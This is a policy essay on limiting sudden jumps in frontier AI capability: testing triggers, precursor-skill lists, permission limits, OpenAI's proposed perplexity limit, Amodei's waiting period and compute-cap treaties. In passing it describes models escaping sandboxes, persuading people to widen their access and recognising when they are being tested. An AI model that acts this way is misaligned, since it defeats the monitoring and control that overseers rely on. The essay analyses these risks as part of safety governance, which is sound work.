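In principle, a developer can't avoid a level-based trigger by splitting a capability gain into small steps, because the trigger depends only on the level the model reaches. The rules that decide when to test are more vulnerable. Suppose a developer must run a full test whenever a model's time horizon has doubled. Starting from a model with a 2-hour horizon, it releases five new versions, each with a horizon 1.35 times as long as the last. No single release doubles the horizon, but the final version has a horizon of about 9 hours.

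If the rule compares each version with the one before, none of them needs a full test, and the fifth crosses the 8-hour line without one. If the rule compares each version with the last fully tested model, the third version needs a full test. Its horizon is about 4.9 hours, above the 2.8-hour warning level but still well short of the line. Anthropic's early practice followed the second rule. According to *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company tested frontier models that had reached four times the compute of the most recently tested one.

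Google DeepMind's 2026 framework also measures change from the last checkpoint that had a full assessment. But a later version needs another full assessment only if the company also believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe enough. A new frontier model always gets a full assessment before its first general release. As with Boeing's MCAS, much may therefore depend on whether the company calls something a new model or a new version of an old one.

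Splitting a jump into several small releases can be legitimate if the developer fully tests each version and gives people time to use it before releasing the next. Progress then becomes gradual, which is what critics of jumps want. Five releases in five weeks would achieve little of this. A rule against splitting therefore needs a fixed comparison period, and it should also require a check that the safeguards have kept up.

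### Warning capabilities below the red line

Developers could also watch for the skills that a dangerous capability requires. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes listing these skills in order, from basic ones to those just short of a "red line", where the risk becomes unacceptable. A list for breaking into networks might include reading programs without their source code, finding unknown flaws, writing code that exploits them and moving through a network unnoticed.

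Apollo Research wants developers to tell government AI institutes about these skills as soon as they find them, before release. It also suggests using the skills as finer triggers in company policies. The machine-code reader supports this idea because it had gained a skill attackers need but couldn't yet break in. Under a graded rule, its score of 71 could have triggered a report to the government and a more realistic break-in exercise.

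This is better than a low warning level on a single scale because the response can grow with the danger. Nearly every frontier model may have the most basic skills on the list, but that is tolerable if those skills trigger only a report. The list would also have shown that the model in the earlier example, which had 150 of 200 cybersecurity skills, was only one skill away from being able to carry out a break-in.

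The method gives no warning if a model gains all four skills at once, though it would still give one if the model gained only three. Even then, nobody may know whether the missing skill will take two years or two weeks to appear. A model might also find a way to do harm without one of the listed skills, which would mean that skill wasn't necessary after all. And someone has to think of the dangerous capability first, so the method does little about the unnamed abilities that OpenAI expects at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

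OpenAI's first framework had four levels, from Low to Critical, and a separate category for unknown risks. The second kept only High and Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the lower levels arguably did nothing, but objects that the company now plans to revise the framework once an unknown risk becomes known, which defeats the purpose of the old category. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added lower levels in April 2026, with proportionate safeguards. These levels cover less severe risks, so they are not quite the same as a list of the skills that lead to a catastrophe.

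Apollo Research wants standards bodies to agree on common lists, with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, leading the early work. Common lists would make it harder for a developer to leave out a skill that its own model has. But the lists would need frequent revision, and standards bodies tend to be slow.

### Limits on permissions and setting

If measuring capability is this unreliable, a developer could limit what a system is able to affect, whatever its abilities. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) take this approach in a report for Apollo Research on loss of control. They set aside the question of which capabilities are dangerous, because they think researchers do not yet understand it well enough. Instead they consider three things outside the model:

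- the deployment context, meaning the use and the environment, such as a power grid or a shop's website
- the affordances, meaning the resources through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection
- the permissions, meaning what people have authorised it to do with those resources

A security firm could run the machine-code reader on a computer with no network connection, let it read program files but not run them, and require an engineer to approve any change. These limits don't depend on the model's score, so a jump from 6 to 71 between tests wouldn't immediately make them out of date. The firm could also apply them from the first day, before the evaluators agree on the score.

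Limits on a model's permissions, tools and connections work best against the danger Stix and colleagues had in mind, an AI system acting outside human control. They do much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal who can read the model's explanation of a program can carry out an attack himself, even if the model has no permissions. They also don't constrain someone who steals the model's weights and can then run them with any tools and connections.

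How well the limits work also depends on the model's capability. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, holds a model only if the model can't break out. The attack on Hugging Face persuaded OpenAI that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems and reach the internet. This is a sensible precaution, but it is another capability test, and a later model could suddenly gain abilities that the tested models lacked. Stix and colleagues add that a very advanced system might persuade people to give it more access.

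Commercial pressure may be a larger problem than escape. An agent that needs approval for every action saves its user little time. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that economic and strategic incentives will erode such limits as systems improve. A developer can slow this erosion by widening access in stages. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research sandboxes to practical work by employees, and another before public release. If a model's capabilities jumped during training, the first review gives OpenAI a chance to discover this while the model still has no live internet access.

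## Rules and proposals that limit the pace or size of advances

OpenAI wrote its own safety reviews and can rewrite them. Laws are harder to drop, but the three main laws on frontier models (the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act) don't restrict a model for improving suddenly or surprising its developer. The companies' own policies come closer to doing so, with triggers for a faster pace of AI research, though not for a large gain by a single model.

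### Triggers in current law

Under the AI Act, training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that the strictest rules apply to it. This trigger is based on inputs. A model can also fall under those rules if its capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This second trigger is based on the level of capability, and the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve. It applies whether a model reaches that level in one leap or in many small steps.

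Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act defines the relevant risks partly by their "reasonably foreseeable" effects. SB 53 similarly covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An ability that no specialist could have foreseen does not clearly meet either definition until somebody discovers it. Its effects are then foreseeable, and the ordinary duties apply. The 2014 American pause on pathogen research had the same weakness.

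The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that describes one way to comply with the Act, covers surprises more fully. Developers who sign it agree to test models in an open-ended way for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". They also agree to estimate when they will first have a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing ones, and they may give the estimate as a range or a probability distribution. Signatories therefore already record a kind of forecast, but a wrong forecast has no consequences by itself. The forecast also concerns broad tiers of risk, so it would not cover a specific skill like reading machine code.

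California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish the capability thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk, but they choose those thresholds themselves. They must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the law gives it no power to hold a model back. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes the same approach and uses the same compute figure. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days.

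The machine-code reader took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is four times the European threshold but less than half the American one, so only the European law treats it as a frontier model. Its developer would have to assess the risks before launching it in Europe, regardless of whether it had scored 71 or the 16 that the forecasters thought likely.

### Triggers in company policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly use level-based triggers, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Each has also written a change-based trigger for AI that speeds up AI research.

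Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress, which METR tried to measure. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework describes AI that has substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the pace of 2020 to 2024. OpenAI's 2025 framework puts self-improvement at its Critical level if a model can do the work of a superhuman research scientist, or if AI produces a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks.

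| Rule | Main condition | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or capabilities that match the most advanced models | Input and level |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations, then thresholds the developer chooses | Input and level |
| Anthropic's policy | Named dangerous capabilities; research progress doubled by AI | Level and change |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | High and Critical capability; research progress five times as fast | Level and change |
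| Google DeepMind's frameworks | Named critical capabilities; research progress about doubled | Level and change |

These triggers are designed to exclude a single jump. A model that was far better than its predecessor but was followed by ordinary progress would not meet Anthropic's requirement that the acceleration be sustained, or OpenAI's that it last for months. This makes sense if the worry is that AI development will accelerate beyond human control, since one large step doesn't show that the next will come sooner. But the triggers don't address the risk that a single model suddenly becomes dangerous.

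The multiples also differ a lot. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic is close to Anthropic's threshold but well short of OpenAI's fivefold standard, even if the two companies used the same baseline. OpenAI has been revising its framework since August, so the fivefold figure may change. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that OpenAI now classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, which in the 2025 framework means roughly that a model is as useful to each researcher as a capable engineering assistant. OpenAI's High level therefore depends on how useful a model is, while its Critical level can also depend on how fast research is going.

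No company has a rule that takes effect when a model exceeds a registered forecast. Google DeepMind's provision for an exceptional increase in capability is the closest to a rule triggered by a sudden jump, but it leads only to a test.

### A common limit on perplexity

In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements that could support shared international standards. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* quotes him as saying that the industry standard would specify a first limit and "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", with further limits to follow.

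Pachocki's example of an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He considers this urgent for several reasons. The Free Press Journal reports that he expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. The loss of OpenAI's models also fell much faster in 2026 than before. He attributes this mainly to long-term research and spending on computation, and only partly to automation, but AI has already helped design the latest models. He thinks AI will help with monitoring too, though probably not quickly enough to keep up with pretraining.

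Unpredictability is a large part of the case for this limit. If OpenAI knew which abilities would appear between losses of 0.68 and 0.70, it could test for those and write an ordinary capability threshold. But the limit would apply at the agreed loss even if every forecast had been right, so it isn't triggered by surprise.

A limit on loss gets around the problem of unpredictable skills, because developers can forecast loss much better than skills. A company that had promised to keep its models' loss above 0.70 would know before a training run whether it was likely to break the promise, and could monitor the loss during the run. With a capability threshold, it might discover only afterwards that the model had jumped past the threshold. However, a limit on loss also stops models that would have been harmless.

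The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki admits the measure's main flaws, including that companies are hard to compare on it, that it misses gains from reasoning, and that its floor is unknown.

A limit would make it harder to compare companies. A company that wants to impress investors has reason to report a low loss, but one that has promised not to go below 0.70 has reason to report a high one. It could leave material like the test text out of its training data, or split text into fewer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. Measuring loss per character would prevent the second method but not the first. Outside evaluators would need to run the test themselves and check the training data.

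The limit is hard to choose because the floor is unknown. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would cover 55% of the remaining distance if the floor were 0.65, but only 17% if it were 0.40. If Pachocki is right that progress near the floor brings larger gains in intelligence, a limit of 0.70 could take effect very late in the first case and early in the second.

The most serious objection seems to be that models can also improve outside pretraining. A developer that stopped at the limit could keep improving its models for years through post-training, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover these gains, but nobody has said what the other measurements would be. Without them, the limit might mostly shift effort from pretraining to methods it doesn't cover.

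Mowshowitz reports that two people at METR welcomed the proposal anyway. Cotra called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits around, and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Her colleague Tenobrus was unsure that it is the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A compute cap lets a company with better algorithms go further each year, whereas a loss limit already takes them into account.

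Mowshowitz agrees that perplexity misses at least half of the picture, but still wants every frontier developer to publish it. At first he mainly wants to track changes from one model to the next within a family, so scores needn't be comparable between companies. He notes that Anthropic prefers to rely on capability evaluations but hasn't named a concrete alternative measure. According to Diario TI, Amodei has since described OpenAI's measure as a step towards a common one, though this isn't a promise to stop at any point.

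IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, partly answered this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, but they don't say how monitorable a model would have to be.

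They also want a limit on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, which would loosen as safety methods improved and people themselves became more capable. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI that was vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". This goes further than Pachocki's argument about monitoring. A model could pass every safety test and still exceed the limit. The proposal is probably the closest any leading developer has come to saying that incomprehensibility alone could justify a restriction.

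### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei set out a three-step plan in September. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He acknowledged that the second step might need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competition law is an obvious obstacle to that step and to Pachocki's limits, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

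The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that passing laws can take too long, so companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime.

His second essay, on 30 November, proposes principles for a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and outside evaluators would work inside the company, much as supervisors do at banks. Two further principles would limit the pace of progress, one through a waiting period and the other through capability thresholds.

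The waiting period applies to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Amodei doesn't want to ban this, because companies have for years used models for routine tasks such as writing code that filters data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without human involvement, and that successor could build the next. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. To draw a line between the two, he would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" may help improve future frontier models.

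Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Anthropic's CEO comparing the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The wait would slow the loop in which AI builds AI. It would also give human researchers time to study the new model first, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

Of the current proposals, this one is closest to a restriction triggered by a jump in capability. It depends on how much better the new model is, and it applies whether or not anyone has shown the model to be dangerous. But the restriction is narrow, because the developer could still sell the model immediately, use it for most other work and apply it to safety research.

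The passage that sets out the wait doesn't define "significantly greater". A regulator would have to choose an earlier model to compare with, a measure, and a threshold. Suppose a gain of 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index triggered the wait, and a company released a model every two months that was 2.3 points better than the last, about the current pace of the frontier. The wait would never apply if the regulator compared each model with the one before, but it would apply to every third release if the regulator compared each with the last model that had to wait.

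Even then, the wait might not slow the company's research much. Until it could use the third model, the company could work with the second, which is only 2.3 points weaker. A rule that covered every improvement would leave it further behind. With a new model every two months, a 60-day wait would keep its research one generation behind the newest model, and a 90-day wait would keep it one or two behind. The wait slows research most after a real jump, when the last permitted model is much weaker than the new one.

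The machine-code reader's score rose almost twelvefold on one narrow test, but its time horizon didn't double. An agency that looked at general capability would probably let the developer use it for research at once, but one that looked for any large unexplained gain might not.

Anthropic has adopted a version of the wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", the company won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The rule covers any advance, so Anthropic doesn't have to decide which ones are significant, but the wait is much shorter. Mynavi News reports that models Anthropic has confirmed as safe for internal use can still do safety and security work during that time. The exemption is sensible, but its boundary is vague, since a better training environment, for example, might make a model both more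 honest and more capable.

### How much time a wait would buy

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. If nothing advances during each wait, the waits delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days, less than three months.

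Even this is probably too generous, because research continues with older models during the wait. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the delay to the full automation of AI research and to the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
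|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. Lifland also assumed that the longer wait would apply to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Amodei's wording covers only significantly better models, so the real delay could be shorter.

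By the same method, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The company's other research continues in the meantime. If the estimate is roughly right, a modest rule about how companies use a finished model can achieve more than a conspicuous delay in training one.

Lifland likes the waiting period and wants a longer one. He disagrees with Amodei about the other pacing principle, under which the authorities could block a model that reached a certain capability without matching improvements in safety and security. A qualified agency such as CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, would set the thresholds. Diario TI notes that the essay gives no values for them. Like the companies' own thresholds, these would depend on a model's capability level, and a sudden jump could get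 past them in the same way. But the developer would no longer decide whether its own model had crossed them.

Amodei wants a well-defined process so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret judgements. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather cap the computation that companies may spend on AI research. An official can check such a cap without knowing what a model can do, so a sudden gain wouldn't make it useless. Tenobrus's point about efficiency applies here too, since each unit of permitted computation would achieve more over time. The cap might partly correct for that, because companies need computation to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods.

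### Proposals to stop

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes slowing down, but Häggström thinks the driver has to stop. This is an argument from unpredictability, since a driver who could see the edge would know how close it was safe to go. It is persuasive if the edge exists and could be anywhere. Amodei would say that research on current models helps people see dangers further ahead, and that other developers are also moving forward.

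Häggström wants companies to stop unilaterally, and finds it obvious that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever their competitors do. He criticizes Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the 60- to 90-day wait without a guarantee that rivals will too. The argument depends on how much one company would delay the others by stopping. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei, points out that Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. If a rival is only a few months behind, a company that stops alone might delay the danger by those months and then lose its influence over what follows. Supporters of a unilateral stop reply that it would also be a powerful warning to the public.

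Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Casar described the AI it targets as "too powerful for humans to control".

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, regulators would need to recognise a forbidden model before it was built, because the only conclusive test of whether people can control an AI is to run it. Capability tests on earlier models would help if progress were smooth. After a sudden jump, however, the first evidence that a developer had broken the law might be the loss of control that the law was meant to prevent. An enforceable ban would therefore probably have to set a measurable limit well below superintelligence.

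The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would limit AI advances by restricting compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors those above 10²². The limit for post-training would be lower. Members could keep using today's AI applications.

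The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the European Union's figure, and the model that read machine code exceeds it by a factor of forty. To enforce the ceiling, countries would move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. Sixteen of these chips running at their full rated speed would need about two years to perform that many operations, so smaller clusters are unlikely to be used for an illegal run.

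A cap on training compute would gradually lose its effect if researchers kept finding ways to train more capable AI with less compute. The draft therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is its most intrusive part, because research is harder to detect than chips. The institute believes the plan would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but concedes that better AI methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

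The halt would stop all progress, both jumps and ordinary advances, so it could be applied without defining a jump or forecasting what a model will do. The loss of ordinary progress will be acceptable to someone who believes that any large training run might produce a catastrophic surprise, but not to someone who thinks most surprises are harmless.

| Proposal | Condition | What it would stop | Who would decide |
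|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's common limits | An agreed loss, with other measures | Further development, until monitoring improves | Developers jointly |
| Anthropic's experiment | Any model that advances the frontier | Use in capability research for 14 days | Anthropic |
| Amodei's legal wait | "Significantly greater capabilities" | The same use for 60 to 90 days or more | A government agency |
| Amodei's thresholds | A capability level without matching safety | Training or deployment | A government agency |
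| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence | Building it, permanently | Congress |
| Draft treaty | More than 10²⁴ training operations | Larger runs and some research | A coalition of states |

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He thinks many years of work may be necessary before anyone can align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and that Amodei seems to expect a domestic slowdown to be enough. That may be a little unfair, since the third step of Amodei's September plan was coordination with authoritarian governments.

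### Who would set the limits

Some critics worry more about who controls AI than about how fast it advances. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker also reports his charge that rules for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write them and keep everyone else out.

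Amodei's law would exempt smaller companies, but it would still make it harder to join the leaders, since a newcomer would have to meet the full requirements as soon as it approached the frontier. Unlike most regulation, though, a waiting period would burden the company with the best model most and give those behind it time to catch up. Pachocki's limit would have the same effect, because only the leader would reach it at first. Either proposal would therefore be an odd way for the company behind it to protect itself, unless that company expects the final rules to be much weaker.

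Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI argued that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever its essays recommend. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, mentions an Anthropic draft bill, reported in October, that aimed to override state laws. Amodei's November essay instead says that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with the regulations. Anthropic's requests to Congress in 2027 will be better evidence of its intentions than either the draft bill or the essay.

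Anthropic's call in June for a slowdown drew similar accusations. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called it a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" about an option the company did not plan to take. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, complained that Anthropic warned of catastrophe, raced ahead anyway and then wanted the government to save people from Anthropic. The waiting period and the training delay have since required some sacrifice from the company, though only a small one by Lifland's figures.

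Mowshowitz supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. In his response to the November essay, he writes that he can't think of a way to specify a risk report that companies like xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. The leading companies already test their models before release, so requiring tests by law would change little unless someone can act on a bad result.

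This criticism applies more strongly to OpenAI's plan, because Diario TI finds no specific role for the government in it. Altman and Brockman say they need others to act because OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and because its September pause hurt its competitive position. An agreement among companies would ease that pressure as long as everyone kept it. But the companies would also decide whether monitoring had improved enough to pass each limit, and all of them would profit from deciding that it had.

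### The American and Chinese governments

The heads of several large AI companies quickly supported Amodei's September essay, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, disagreed, and Washington called the idea a hoax. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed later that month never to "stifle" AI.

His administration has preferred voluntary measures. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies agreed to develop safety standards and best practices, and Amodei notes that the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. Altman presents the perplexity proposal as a way to carry out the accord. That could give Pachocki's limit some official standing without a new law, but companies wouldn't be obliged to accept it. Legislation may have a better chance in January, when a new Congress meets.

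China is the main reason Amodei gives for slowing down without stopping. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland's model is right and a 60- to 90-day wait delays the later stages of automation by 3.5 to 5 months, a law that applied only in the US could use up most of a six-month lead, or less than half of a twelve-month one. Amodei proposes preserving the lead through export controls on advanced chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. These measures make sense as a way to gain time for a pause, but they may also make Beijing less willing to negotiate one.

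The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes a coordinated slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control, because well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to agree. In September, the United States and China took the much smaller step of agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks, which Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls an AI dialogue. The channel could help each side learn about an accident sooner, but it does not limit what either country's companies may train.
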